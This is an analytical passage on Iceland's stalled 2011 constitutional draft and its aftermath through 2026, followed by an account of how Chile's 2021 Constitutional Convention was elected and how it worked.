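The Althingi never held a final vote on the draft. It had 21 months between receiving the text in July 2011 and the general election of April 2013, and it spent most of them deciding how to proceed. When a bill was ready, the opposition threatened to filibuster it, and the majority let it lapse.

### What Article 79 required

Under Article 79 of the constitution in force, two successive parliaments must approve any amendment, with a general election between them. Iceland has no separate procedure for adopting a new constitution, so the 2011 draft had to go through the same steps, which Constitute Project's *Iceland 1944 (rev. 2013)* gives in English:

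1. The sitting Althingi passes the bill after three readings, as with any other law.
2. Parliament dissolves at once, and voters elect a new one.
3. The new Althingi passes the same text without changing it.
4. The president confirms it.

Article 79 requires a referendum only for a change to the status of the national church. On any other constitutional change, voters have a say only through the general election.

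Because passing an amendment ends parliament's term, this procedure gives a government good reason to wait until an election is due anyway. Voters had elected the sitting Althingi in April 2009 for four years, so the bill had to pass by the spring of 2013. Opponents could block it without outvoting it if they kept the debate going until then. If that failed, they could still win the election and reject the text in the new parliament.

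### Fifteen months without a bill

Thorarensen writes that the governing parties took no position on the draft's contents and hesitated over how to turn it into a bill. Eventually they decided to ask the voters first.

An advisory referendum was planned alongside the presidential election at the end of June 2012, when turnout would be higher. The Independence Party and the Progressive Party stopped this with a filibuster, prolonging the debate so that no vote could take place. Gylfason recalls in openDemocracy's *Democracy on ice* that the same parties complained they had too little time to consider the draft. The Althingi approved a referendum for October instead, by 35 votes to 15 with 13 abstentions.

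On 20 October 2012, 115,890 of 236,850 registered voters took part, a turnout of 48.9%. A majority answered yes to all six questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Yes, share of answers | Yes, share of all registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the Council's proposals form the basis of a new constitution? | 73,509 | 36,302 | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| Should natural resources that are not privately owned become national property? | 84,760 | 17,470 | 82.9% | 35.8% |
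| Should the constitution have provisions on a national church? | 58,455 | 43,914 | 57.1% | 24.7% |
| Should voters have more scope to elect individual candidates? | 78,451 | 21,660 | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Should votes carry equal weight in all parts of the country? | 66,653 | 33,590 | 66.5% | 28.1% |
| Should a certain share of voters be able to demand a referendum? | 72,633 | 26,440 | 73.3% | 30.7% |

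Some sources report 67% support on the first question and others 64%, because 4,759 people cast a valid ballot but did not answer it. The yes vote was 66.9% of the 109,811 answers and 64.2% of the 114,570 valid ballots. Thorarensen uses the lower figure and Gylfason the higher. But Gylfason is wrong to call it 67% of the electorate, since only 31% of registered voters said yes.

The wording of the first question caused a longer argument. Voters had agreed that the Council's proposals should be the "basis" of a bill, which left open how much the Althingi could change. According to Thorarensen, the strongest supporters held that parliament was democratically obliged to adopt the proposals without changing their substance. But voters had asked for one such change in the referendum, a provision on the national church, which the Council's draft had left to ordinary law.

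### The bill and its last night

The majority in the Althingi decided to change the wording where necessary but leave the substance alone, except on the church. It gave the text to a group of lawyers, who, according to Gylfason, went beyond their instructions and rewrote the clause on natural resources. The parliamentary committee in charge restored the original wording. Alþingi's *Constitutional Bill for a new constitution for the Republic of Iceland* (2012) gives the English text of the bill, which six of the committee's members sponsored. The committee later adopted several suggestions from the Venice Commission.

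By early 2013, 32 of the 63 members of parliament, a majority of one, had declared in writing that they wanted the bill passed before the election. The Independence Party and the Progressives threatened another filibuster. The bill's supporters could end the debate by a vote but were reluctant to do so.

Margrét Tryggvadóttir, a member for the Movement, a small opposition party, tried to force a decision. The Althingi was about to vote on a shorter bill that would change only the procedure for amending the constitution. Her amendment would have replaced the contents of that bill with the entire new constitution, including the preamble. If the amendment had reached the floor, every member would have had to vote on the constitution in public. Gylfason and his allies wanted this because they suspected the constitution would fail in a secret ballot.

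The Althingi never voted on the amendment. At two in the morning, in the last session before the recess, its presiding officer put the shorter bill to a vote without first presenting the amendment. Gylfason considers this a breach of parliamentary procedure. Jóhanna Sigurðardóttir, the outgoing prime minister, called it the saddest day of her 35 years in parliament.

In April the Independence Party and the Progressives won the election and formed a government. They had no intention of reviving the bill.

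### Competing explanations

Gylfason blames politicians who were protecting boat owners from paying the full price for their fishing licences. Some rural members would also have lost their seats if every vote had carried equal weight. He adds that the new government's first act was to cut taxes for the boat owners.

The events support part of this account. The same two parties filibustered to delay the referendum and threatened to do so again to stop the bill, and Gylfason says the lawyers tried to change the substance of only one clause, the one on natural resources. But the evidence about motives is circumstantial. The Independence Party had opposed an elected assembly since 2009, before anyone had drafted a fishing clause, and it could have had other reasons to object to a process led by its rivals.

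Gylfason's own evidence also points to a lack of will among the bill's supporters. He reports pockets of passive resistance in both governing parties, and well-connected Council members had warned him that support in parliament was weak. Before the end, one member of parliament wrote to him, "I smell sulfur". The opposition could not have stopped a vote if all 32 signatories had been willing to cut off the debate.

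However, cutting off debate was a drastic step by Icelandic standards, and members may have hesitated for that reason alone. Politicians call the rule that allows it, Article 71 of the Althingi's rules of procedure, the "nuclear option". The rule caused an uproar in July 2025, when another government was trying to pass a fishing-fee bill. Iceland Monitor's *Grave concerns over request for Parliamentary memo* (2025) reports that one of the governing parties had requested a briefing on the rule in May, two days after the first reading began. The opposition called the debate a farce. The government used the rule anyway, so a determined majority can overcome a filibuster even on a fishing bill.

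Thorarensen puts more weight on how reformers designed the process. In her view, they treated constitution-making as non-political and tried to bypass the elected parliament, which was bound to fail because the parties would eventually have to take a position. They then gave the Althingi about four months to examine a complete constitution, a deadline she calls wholly unrealistic. She also argues that no advisory referendum could take away the freedom of members of parliament to vote as they see fit, which Article 48 of the constitution protects by binding them only to their own convictions.

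She is right about the time, and the governing parties caused more of the delay than the opposition did. The filibuster delayed the referendum by less than four months, from the end of June to 20 October. Most of the preceding year had passed without a bill, and the Althingi could have used that time to examine the text.

Her claim that the process was bound to fail is harder to accept. Only one member of parliament had voted against setting up the assembly, and the Progressives, who had demanded it, changed sides later. Leaving the parties out of the drafting may have made it easier for them to abandon the result, as Hudson suspects, but they had supported the project at the start.

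Other critics point to the turnout. Fewer than a third of registered voters approved the draft, whereas the present constitution could take effect in 1944 only if a majority of all eligible voters approved it. But low turnout cannot explain why the opposition resisted the draft, because its filibuster came before the referendum. The filibuster probably also lowered the turnout by keeping the vote off the presidential ballot.

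Turnout may help explain why ignoring the result did so little political damage. Six months after the referendum, voters gave power to the two parties that had obstructed the bill. Gylfason attributes this to the Progressives' promise of relief on household debts, and says the parties hardly mentioned the constitution in the campaign. If he is right, many voters supported the draft, but not strongly enough to base their vote on it.

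The election also mattered because, even if the Althingi had passed the bill that March, the next Althingi would have had to pass it again unchanged, and opponents controlled that one. Passing the bill in March might have changed the campaign by making the constitution an issue, or embarrassed the winners into accepting a text that voters and the previous parliament had both approved. Otherwise, the draft would have failed a few months later even without the filibuster.

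### Attempts since 2013

The shorter bill that Tryggvadóttir tried to amend did become law. The old Althingi passed it before the election and the new one confirmed it on 5 July 2013, so Article 79 was no obstacle when the parties agreed. The bill added a second way to amend the constitution, available until 30 April 2017. An amendment that won two thirds of the votes in the Althingi went to a referendum six to nine months later, with no election in between. To pass, it needed a majority of valid votes and yes votes from at least 40% of all eligible voters.

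None of the proposals in the 2012 referendum would have met that standard. Forty percent of the electorate was 94,740 people, and even national ownership of natural resources won only 84,760 votes. At a turnout of 48.9%, a proposal would have needed yes votes from about 82% of voters.

The temporary rule expired unused. The closest attempt came in the 2015–16 session, when Prime Minister Sigurður Ingi Jóhannsson, whose Progressive Party had helped to block the 2011 draft, introduced a bill with three new articles on the environment, natural resources and referendums. The bill took up several of the Council's subjects but not its whole design. On natural resources, a draft written for use under the temporary rule was milder than the Council's text because it generally required a reasonable fee instead of the full price. The Althingi did not adopt Jóhannsson's bill. In March 2017, ConstitutionNet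 reported that Iceland's president had said it was time to amend the constitution, but by then the temporary rule had less than two months left.

Katrín Jakobsdóttir, who became prime minister later that year, tried to work through the party leaders and revise the constitution a few parts at a time. A draft amendment of May 2019 declared that Iceland's natural resources belonged to the nation and that nobody could own them or use them permanently.

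Her government also consulted the public again, through a deliberative poll in November 2019. In a deliberative poll, people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues with the help of balanced information and then answer again, so researchers can see whether discussion changes their views. A booklet from the University of Iceland gave participants background on six topics, with arguments for and against each proposal. According to the booklet, the government would use a report on the results when it drafted its bills. The poll was a more careful way to learn what people thought than the one-day forum of 2010, but participants had no more control over what politicians did with their answers.

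In October 2020, supporters of the 2011 draft petitioned the Althingi to complete the constitutional reform it had started. The petition had more than 43,000 signatures, equal to about 17% of the electorate. The draft would have let 10% of voters put a bill before parliament, but that rule had no legal force because the draft had not been enacted.

The party leaders could not agree on a joint proposal, so Jakobsdóttir introduced a bill in her own name in January 2021. It covered natural resources, the environment, the Icelandic language, and the presidency and government. The bill never reached a final vote, and the Althingi's term ended that autumn. In a July 2021 poll, most Icelanders still wanted a new constitution.

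These failures weaken the argument that the 2011 draft failed mainly because it bypassed politicians. Prime ministers Jóhannsson and Jakobsdóttir proposed far shorter texts, and Jakobsdóttir spent years consulting the other parties, but their bills failed too. The more likely cause seems to be that the parties disagreed about the substance, especially natural resources, and that a procedure requiring lasting agreement gave each of them ways to block change.

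### The 2026 referendum

The ignored vote of 2012 came up again when Iceland held another advisory referendum. In March 2026, the government proposed asking voters whether to resume the EU membership talks that had stopped in 2013 (Government of Iceland, *Government proposes referendum on whether to return to EU accession talks*, 2026). If the talks succeeded, a second referendum would follow on whether to join.

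Hjörtur Hjartarson, a board member of Iceland's Constitution Society, used the occasion to demand that politicians commit to respecting the result. In *Landlægur misskilningur um þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslu*, a July article in the regional newspaper Skessuhorn, he wrote that many Icelanders, including a well-known poet who had just written about the coming vote, wrongly believed the 2012 referendum had been annulled. The Supreme Court had annulled the 2010 election of drafters, not the referendum. He argued that people find it hard to believe a parliament would disregard a vote it had called, so they remember a legal reason that did not exist.

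Two days before the referendum he published another article, *Virðir Alþingi úrslit þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslunnar 29. ágúst?*, in Skessuhorn. He quoted the National Electoral Commission's booklet for voters, which mentioned that the government had said it intended to follow the result. He argued that the booklet included this statement only because of what had happened in 2012. By his count, the Althingi had called five referendums on its own initiative and had followed every result except the one on the constitution.

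He goes too far in calling it the only reason. The 2026 vote was also advisory, so voters needed to know what the government would do with the result. The British government made a similar promise before the 2016 Brexit referendum, without having ignored an earlier referendum. Still, the booklet shows that officials thought the question needed an answer.

The old dispute about constituent power underlies this. Hjartarson writes that the nation makes the constitution, so when the Althingi calls a referendum, the result binds it politically and morally, whatever the law requires. Thorarensen would reply that the existing constitution gives the decision to members of parliament and that only its own procedure can take it away from them. Guðmundsdóttir (2026), in *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, opposes the draft on different grounds, objecting that it was written mainly by well-known people and activists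 while the country was still in shock from the crash.

On 29 August 2026, voters rejected new EU membership talks by 52.8% to 47.2% in the final count, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026). EUalive's *Iceland rejects restarting EU talks in blow to Brussels* (2026) notes that the prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, had campaigned for a yes. The result was expected to end discussion of membership until at least 2028. It was a fairly easy test of the government's promise, since following a no vote only meant leaving the talks closed, whereas respecting the 2012 result would have required two parliaments to pass a complete constitution.

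The result also removed one possible reason to reopen the constitution. In April, the University of Iceland's law institute had given the Althingi's foreign affairs committee an opinion, *Álitsgerð um nauðsyn stjórnarskrárbreytinga* (2026), on which constitutional amendments EU membership would require and when.

### Equal votes without a new constitution

One of the draft's aims, making votes more equal, may still become law, at least in part. The government that took office in 2024 promised to achieve this through election law. In *Breyting á kosningalögum nr. 112/2021* (2025), the Justice Ministry acknowledged that rural votes still counted for more than votes in the Reykjavík area and planned to change this within the limits of the existing constitution.

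A working group proposed a way to do so in September 2026. One of its three members was Þorkell Helgason, the mathematician who had served on the Icelandic Council. According to Iceland Review's *Election Reform Plan Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats in Alþingi* (2026), the group would keep 63 seats and divide them among the six districts in proportion to their registered voters. Each district would have six fixed seats, and the other 27 would be adjustment seats, which bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the national vote. The 2021 election had 54 district seats and only 9 adjustment seats (*Útreikningur á úthlutun þingsæta 2021*).

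The plan would largely achieve the equal votes that 66.5% supported in 2012. It could not guarantee complete equality, because Article 31 of the constitution gives every district at least six seats regardless of population, which may still favour the smallest one. The draft would also have put equal votes in the constitution, where a later parliament could not remove them by changing the election law.

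Unlike an ordinary law, a change to how seats are allocated requires a two-thirds majority in the Althingi under Article 31, which means 42 votes if all 63 members take part. The three governing parties won 36 seats in 2024, so they would need support from the opposition. They would not have to hold an election and pass the law a second time, however, as they would for a constitutional amendment.

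The plan leaves out the draft's other main proposals, including national ownership of natural resources, referendums at the request of voters and more choice between individual candidates. The government's programme for the winter did not appear to include them either. In *Þingmálaskrá vetrarins*, Sigurbjörnsdóttir and Sæberg (2026) highlighted bills on subjects such as criminal procedure and a social media ban, but no new constitution. As of 17 September, the working group's plan was before the Althingi, and the justice minister had proposed a parliamentary committee to consider it.

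## Who was elected to Chile's Convention?

Voters elected all 155 members of Chile's Convention in May 2021, and the finished draft would go straight to a binding referendum, without a vote in Congress. In Iceland, by contrast, a court annulled the drafters' election and parliament had the final say on their text. But most of Chile's registered voters did not take part in the election, and the parties of the right, which had won 39% of the vote in 2017, won too few seats to block anything.

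### From Pinochet's constitution to the protests

Augusto Pinochet's military regime wrote the 1980 constitution without democratic participation and had it approved in a referendum that lacked democratic guarantees. As Nolte (2022) explains in *Chile's Constitutional Reform Process Rebooted*, the regime wanted to protect its own interests and shield its free-market reforms from later governments. The opposition had to accept this constitution to begin the return to democracy, which came in 1990. Since then, politicians have amended the text about 60 times and removed most of its openly authoritarian parts.

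They left in place the requirements for large majorities in Congress to change many important policies. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo (2023) argue in *Chile's failed constitutional intent* that these requirements made agreement harder, as did an electoral system that pushed the parties into two opposing blocs until 2015. Demands for reform of education, health care and pensions built up for more than a decade.

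Eduardo Frei, a former president, called for a new constitution during the 2010 presidential election. The winner, Sebastián Piñera, opposed the idea. Michelle Bachelet, president from 2014 to 2018, consulted the public widely and presented a draft shortly before she left office, but Piñera returned to power and Congress did not take it further. After the 2019 protests, Soto Martínez (2019) reviewed Bachelet's draft chapter by chapter for the Library of Congress in *Análisis comparativo entre la Constitución vigente y el proyecto de reforma constitucional*. Another of her bills was among the seven that Congress merged into the law creating the new constitutional process.

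The protests began in October 2019, when the government raised metro fares in Santiago by 30 pesos, less than 10 US cents. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, quote the crowds' reply, "it's not 30 pesos; it's been 30 years". On 25 October more than 1.2 million people marched in Santiago.

The movement had no clear leaders for the government to negotiate with. People met in local assemblies to discuss a new constitution, usually without party representatives, according to Rozas-Bugueño's *Between Hope and Disaffection*. The Loop's *In search of legitimacy* reports that in a survey that December, 2% of Chileans trusted political parties and 3% trusted Congress.

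### The agreement of November 2019

The parties nevertheless made the deal. On 15 November most of them signed the *Acuerdo Por la Paz Social y la Nueva Constitución*, a two-page agreement that fixed the main rules:

- A first referendum would ask whether voters wanted a new constitution, and whether sitting members of Congress should fill half the seats in the body that wrote it.
- The drafting body would need two thirds of its members to approve each article, and could not change this rule.
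- It would have nine months, with one possible extension of three.
- It would do nothing except write a constitution, and would dissolve afterwards.
- Voters would accept or reject the text in a second referendum, with compulsory voting.

The Communist Party did not sign the deal. The right-wing Independent Democratic Union joined at the last minute after a hard internal debate. The name "convention" was also a concession to the right. Mario Desbordes, the president of National Renewal, another right-wing party, had asked the negotiators to avoid the words "constituent assembly" so that more politicians on his side would accept the deal.

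Congress wrote the agreement into the existing constitution in December and added limits on the draft's content. The amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.200* (Diario Oficial, 2019), required the draft to keep Chile a democratic republic and respect final court judgments and the international treaties in force. A quarter of the Convention's members could complain to the Supreme Court about a breach of procedure, but the law barred complaints about the draft's content, so no court could enforce the limits on it.

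The law also barred the Convention from claiming sovereignty, so Congress rejected in advance the idea that an assembly empowered to write a constitution outranks existing state institutions.

The two-thirds rule gave a minority only limited protection. A blocking minority could keep an article out of the draft, but it could not retain the matching article of the 1980 constitution instead, because the new constitution would replace the old one entirely. The 1980 constitution would survive only if the whole project failed, either in the Convention or at the final referendum.

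### The 2020 referendum

The pandemic delayed the first referendum by six months, to 25 October 2020. A new constitution won 78% of the vote, and 79% wanted a fully elected convention to write it. Turnout was 51%, so about 40% of registered voters supported a new constitution, compared with 31% for Iceland's draft in 2012. Nolte notes that the three wealthiest communes of Santiago voted against a new constitution.

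### How the election worked

Under the November agreement, Chileans would elect the drafters the same way they elect the Chamber of Deputies, from 28 districts with three to eight seats each. Voters mark one candidate, and the vote also counts for that candidate's list. Officials then divide each list's total by one, two, three and so on, and the seats go to the largest results.

This method, named after Victor D'Hondt, favours groups that run together. Suppose one list in a three-seat district wins 42% of the vote, and three rival lists share the other 58% almost equally. The first list wins two seats, because half of 42 is more than any rival's total. If the rivals had run as one list, they would have won two of the three seats.

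Civil society groups and academics pressed for changes to the system for electing deputies, and Congress made several in 2020. Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.216* (2020) allowed independents to form their own lists in a district if they shared a slogan and a programme. Each candidate needed signatures equal to 0.4% of the district's voters in the last election of deputies, a threshold Congress later lowered. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo write that the parties let independents in "to their own peril". Desbordes, a politician on the right, was one of the law's ten sponsors.

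The same law required every list to alternate women and men, starting with a woman. Districts with an even number of seats had to elect equal numbers of women and men, and in districts with an odd number the difference could be no more than one. If the results in a district broke this rule, the lowest-polling winner of the over-represented sex lost the seat to the highest-polling unelected candidate of the other sex, from the same party or list where possible.

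Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.298* (2020) reserved 17 of the original 155 seats for Indigenous peoples, which left 138 for the districts. The Mapuche had seven, the Aymara two, and eight smaller peoples one each. Indigenous voters could use either the general ballot or a separate one for their own people's candidates. A proposal for an Afro-Chilean seat failed in Congress.

### Votes and seats

The election took place on 15 and 16 May 2021, with a turnout of 43.4%. The 138 district seats went to these lists:

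| List | Votes | Share of votes | Seats | Share of district seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vamos por Chile (the right's joint list) | 1,174,502 | 20.6% | 37 | 26.8% |
| Apruebo Dignidad (Communists, the left-wing Broad Front and allies) | 1,070,361 | 18.7% | 28 | 20.3% |
| List of the People (anti-establishment independents, mostly on the left) | 927,603 | 16.2% | 26 | 18.8% |
| Lista del Apruebo (Socialists, Christian Democrats and other centre-left parties) | 825,397 | 14.5% | 25 | 18.1% |
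| Non-Neutral Independents (centrist and progressive independents) | 473,194 | 8.3% | 11 | 8.0% |
| Constituent Social Movements (left-wing independents) | 243,986 | 4.3% | 3 | 2.2% |
| Other lists of independents | 408,289 | 7.1% | 7 | 5.1% |
| Independents outside any list | 232,020 | 4.1% | 1 | 0.7% |
| Smaller parties | 355,902 | 6.2% | 0 | 0% |

An article needed the votes of two thirds of the 155 members, or at least 104, so the smallest minority that could block it was 52. Abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no, because the rule counted all sitting members.

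The right was 15 seats short of being able to block an article, and two short of the 39 members needed to take a procedural complaint to the Supreme Court. Everyone else had 118 seats, enough to pass an article without the right even if 14 of them refused to vote for it. But Couso warned in *Chile Elects its Constitution-Making Body* that the left-leaning majority was badly fragmented. No other list could block an article on its own either, though some pairs could, such as Apruebo Dignidad and the Lista del Apruebo, which had 53 seats between them.

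The electoral system did not cause the right's weakness, since it gave the right 37 district seats and strict proportionality would have given it about 28. The right benefited from running as a single list, while the independents were split across dozens of lists and won 35% of the seats with 40% of the vote. The right would have lacked a veto even without the reserved seats, because the same share of 155 district seats would have given it about 42, ten too few.

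The choice of a fully elected convention probably mattered more. A mixed convention would have had 172 members, half of them chosen by Congress from its own ranks. The right held 46% of the Chamber of Deputies. If it had taken that share of the congressional half and repeated its May result in the elected half, it would have had about 63 members, more than the 58 needed to block an article.

The parties agreed on the two-thirds rule 18 months before the election, without knowing who would need it. The right could easily have used the rule to block proposals if it had repeated its 2017 result, but after the 2021 election it had to find 15 allies each time.

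### How many independents?

Sources give very different counts of independent members because they define "independent" differently. Forty-eight members ran outside the party lists. *Chile's Constitutional Convention*, from the United Nations Development Programme, adds the 17 Indigenous members to these, for a total of 65.

Parties also ran non-members on their lists. The three main party lists won 90 seats, but *Writing a constitution without parties?* counts only 50 party members in the whole Convention, which leaves about 40 independents on party lists. Adding the 48 independents elected outside those lists gives 88, Nolte's figure, and adding the Indigenous members gives 105. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez count 103, which matches Rozas-Bugueño's finding that 52 of the 155 members formally belonged to a party.

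Rozas-Bugueño also looked at members' political histories. Of the 103 members who did not formally belong to a party (about two thirds of the Convention), 49 had established political ties. Only 54 (about a third of the Convention) had none.

### In what sense was the Convention representative?

The reformers of 2020 wanted an assembly that looked like the country, which political scientists call descriptive representation. They succeeded in balancing the sexes, as women won 77 seats, or 49.7%, and made up 51.3% of the electoral roll, according to figures in El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Participación de independientes en elecciones para la convención* (2021). The correction of results helped men more than women, giving seats to seven men and four women who would otherwise have lost. Members were 21 to 78 years old and averaged 44.5, so their ages were probably similar to those of other Chilean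 adults.

The Indigenous members held 11% of the seats, and nearly 13% of the population had identified as Indigenous in the 2017 census. However, only 23% of the 1.24 million people entitled to an Indigenous ballot used one, although others may have voted on the general ballot. Each reserved seat represented about 15,400 valid votes on average, compared with 41,400 for a district seat. The Yaghan, a people of the far south, had one candidate, who won with 61 votes. Such differences are hard to reconcile with the principle that all votes should count equally, but the Yaghan had only 170 registered voters and could never have won a seat in an ordinary district.

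The Convention was much less representative of Chile by occupation. It had 59 lawyers, 38% of all members, along with seven law students and 20 teachers. But its members did not come from the usual elite. Good Authority's *Chile elected delegates to draft a new constitution* reports that 27% of members had attended private school, and that very few came from the handful of schools that supply Chile's top executives. The head of the country's most powerful business organisation said it did not know the independents who had won.

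Many members came from activism. Rozas-Bugueño found that 73 of the 155 belonged to civic organisations, most often regional, environmental or feminist ones. Members from outside Santiago and those without party ties were more likely to belong to one. I-CONnect's *Political Representation in the Chilean Constituent Convention* discusses Aninat's argument that the Convention offered a new idea of political representation, separate from the parties, and that fragmentation was its weakness.

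The widest gap was political. The right's share of the vote almost halved between 2017 and the Convention election in May 2021, then recovered in the congressional elections that November. Nolte points out that the groups that dominated the Convention never had a majority outside it. He attributes part of the difference to the May election's low turnout and larger than usual share of young voters.

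Low turnout cannot explain all of the result, since parties of every kind were deeply unpopular and voters had unusually many independents to choose from. No one can know how the absent voters would have voted. But the 8.4 million people who did not vote outnumbered the 6.5 million who did, and the law already required them to vote on the finished draft.

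## How did Chile's Convention work, and what did it write?

The Convention first met on 4 July 2021, in the old Congress building in Santiago. Police and demonstrators clashed outside, some members shouted over the national anthem, and the official in charge suspended the opening ceremony. When the session resumed, the members elected Elisa Loncón, a Mapuche linguist, as president with 96 votes.

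The Convention's members had at most a year, and they spent nearly three months of it writing their own rules. Congress had fixed the two-thirds threshold but let them decide most other procedures. Debate on the constitution itself began on 18 October, the second anniversary of the start of the protests.

### From proposal to article

Ginsburg and Álvarez (2023) describe the procedure in *It's the procedures, stupid*. An article went through these stages:

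1. A group of about eight to 16 members proposed it. Members of the public could also propose articles, through popular initiatives.
2. One of seven thematic committees voted on the general idea and then on the wording. A simple majority was enough.
3. The plenary, in which all the members sat, voted on both again, and two thirds had to agree.
4. If the plenary said no, the committee could revise the article and try once more. A second rejection was final.
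5. If the plenary said yes, the article entered the draft and members could not reopen it.
6. In the last weeks, a Harmonisation Commission made up of members looked for contradictions and corrected the drafting.

The rights of nature took this route. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a popular initiative proposing them gathered enough signatures in early 2022 for the Convention to consider it. The environment committee then sent the plenary an ambitious first report of 40 articles, and the plenary rejected almost all of it. In March the plenary approved the committee's second proposal. Article 18 of the final text, in Constitute Project's English version, grants nature the rights in the constitution that can apply to it.

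Other committees had similar trouble. The plenary rejected 93 of the 95 articles in the political system committee's first report, as Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo recount. It also sent back 36 of the first 50 articles on rights, according to Fundación Jaime Guzmán's *Comisión de Derechos Fundamentales de la Convención Constitucional* (2022), a critical report from a conservative think tank.

The procedure was partly meant to work this way. Sebastián Soto, the academic who first suggested it, wanted committees to learn what the plenary would accept and then revise their proposals. But each committee had 15 to 33 members, who had joined partly out of interest in its subject. Thirteen enthusiasts on a committee of 25 could approve an article that would need 104 votes in the plenary.

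### What small groups could gain

These rules suited a small group with a single cause. Such a group needed few signatures to propose an article and had two attempts at passing it, and nobody could remove the article once the plenary had approved it. The group still needed votes from many other members, but they had little reason to oppose an article that did not hurt their own causes. The draft had no maximum length, so including one group's article did not require leaving out another's.

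The 17 Indigenous members bargained most effectively. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo explain that moderates and the more radical left backed the Indigenous members' plan for a plurinational state, which recognises several nations within one country, in exchange for their support on other matters. Only two articles from the political system committee's first report survived, one on the plurinational state and one on the self-determination of Indigenous peoples.

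Ginsburg and Álvarez think the Convention's worst mistake was adopting articles one at a time, with no way to revisit them and no final vote on the whole text. Iceland's Council had held a final vote, and many who had recommended a similar procedure for Chile assumed the Convention would do the same. But the Convention's members feared that a final vote would let opponents veto a year's work.

The complete draft would probably have passed a final vote, since the members who had approved the articles separately had enough votes to approve them together. Holding that vote could still have changed the bargaining, because each group would have had to consider whether enough other members could accept the whole text. It would have done little for the right, which had too few seats to block the draft.

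### Majorities without the right

The other members had enough seats to pass articles without the right, but they disagreed on many issues and formed no stable coalition. In the political system committee, moderates made short-lived alliances, sometimes with the left and sometimes with the right. They helped approve reports in committee so that the work could continue, then voted against parts of them in the plenary. Because the right voted against most proposals, moderates could join it to defeat the ones they thought too extreme.

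The dispute over the Senate shows how this worked. Right-wing members wanted to keep the political system much as it was, while some on the left wanted a single chamber. Moderates proposed replacing the Senate with a weaker second chamber representing the regions, and the Convention adopted roughly that. The members also dropped plans for a vice-president and for a chief of cabinet who would share power with the president. Some members on the left felt betrayed, and the right was not satisfied either.

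In *The Rechazo* (2022), Patricio Fernández, a member of the Convention and the founder of the magazine *The Clinic*, describes how the right came to be left out. Some members had come straight from the street protests and announced at the start that they would not work with the right. They were never a majority, but he says they took the lead, and that he and other members with more political experience lacked the courage to stand up to their resentments. "We were used to fighting, but not to building," he writes.

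A former centre-left member quoted by GIGA agrees that it was a great error not to talk to those on the right who had come in good faith. GIGA replies that nobody can know how far the right would have compromised, and that it is unrealistic to expect a two-thirds majority not to pursue its own ideas. Both points are fair, but the majority also had a practical reason to seek agreement, because it needed the country's approval in a referendum and most registered voters had not voted in the Convention election.

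### The popular initiatives

The amendment that created the Convention did not mention public participation, so the members wrote it into their own rules. *The Citizen Initiative in Chile's constitution-making (2021–2023)* (Soto Barrientos, Suárez and Alemparte, 2025) gives the fullest account of the popular initiatives. Anyone aged 16 or over, including foreign residents and Chileans abroad, could sign as many as seven. An initiative with at least 15,000 signatures, from four or more regions, had the same standing as a proposal from members, and a committee had to debate and vote on it.

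| Stage | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 6,105 |
| Ruled inadmissible | 2,350 |
| Returned for correction and not corrected in time | 1,259 |
| Published for signature | 2,496 |
| Reached 15,000 signatures | 78 |

In all, 1,005,771 people signed at least one initiative, equivalent to about one for every 15 registered voters, and they gave 2.8 million signatures in total. In Iceland, 204 people had written all the formal proposals, although signing an initiative online takes much less effort than writing one. Individuals also submitted most of Chile's proposals, 89.3% according to the regional news site El Maule Informa.

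Five initiatives went to more than one committee, so the committees made 83 decisions. They approved 34, approved seven in part, rejected 41 and ruled one inadmissible. It is much harder to say how many of the 78 shaped the final text, because the available counts range from three to 69:

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| The Convention's participation secretariat, by comparing contents | 23 fully in the draft, 46 partly, 9 not at all |
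| The same secretariat, by following initiatives through the votes | 17 reached the plenary and 12 entered the draft |
| Some outside analysts | 1 adopted whole and 2 in part |

Heiss Bendersky (2025) gives the two lower counts in *Iniciativas populares de norma como innovación democrática institucional* and explains that an initiative could formally fail even though members put the same idea into the draft in other words. Members could also merge several initiatives, or find that an approved article already covered the point. Eurac Research, a research centre in Italy, also counts 12.

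Twelve seems the most reasonable count of adopted initiatives, or 15% of those that qualified. The much higher figure of 69 measures how far the draft and the initiatives agreed. The secretariat published that figure while the Harmonisation Commission was still revising the text, and Soto Barrientos and colleagues think it was probably too optimistic.

None of these counts shows that an initiative caused an article to be included. An initiative for a right to decent housing collected 21,896 signatures, and Article 51 of the draft contained such a right, but a left-leaning Convention might well have added it anyway. Nobody seems to have compared each initiative with successive drafts, as Hudson did for Iceland. Many initiatives also arrived after committee members had agreed on the main points, and their authors had little chance to present them. Heiss Bendersky concludes that an initiative's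 success depended mostly on whether the majority already liked it.

The initiatives on abortion fit her view. One in favour and one against collected enough signatures. The Convention rejected the one against and adopted the one in favour, which was the only initiative the plenary approved in full.

### "Not with My Money"

The most popular initiative, "Not with My Money," had 60,852 signatures but failed. It would have guaranteed that workers owned the savings in their individual accounts at Chile's private pension funds, and that the state could not take or redistribute that money. Most members of the Convention disliked the private pension system, and the rights committee rejected the initiative, along with a similar one that had 16,944 signatures. The Convention adopted parts of a rival initiative, from a movement against the private funds, for a public social security system based on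 solidarity.

The refusal gave the right an effective argument. On 31 March 2022, Bernardo Fontaine, a right-wing member, said on the front page of the newspaper *Las Últimas Noticias* that workers would no longer own their pension savings. This was misleading, since refusing to add a guarantee does not expropriate the funds. But a worker who had signed the initiative could reasonably ask why the Convention would not put the guarantee in writing. Opponents could also say that the Convention had promised to listen to the people and then rejected their most popular request.

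A poll at the start of April found that 46% of respondents intended to reject the constitution, up ten points from a week earlier. Soto Barrientos and colleagues link the growing opposition to the refusal of initiatives like this one, though the poll doesn't show how much of it came from the pension decision rather than other complaints about the Convention.

Heiss Bendersky defends the Convention's right to reject initiatives. An initiative only let people propose an article, and she does not think 10,000 or 15,000 signatures should override an elected assembly. Even the 60,852 people who signed "Not with My Money" were equivalent to about 0.4% of the electorate. She adds that organisations with money and access to the media were better at collecting signatures, and that the pension funds and their supporters lobbied for their cause.

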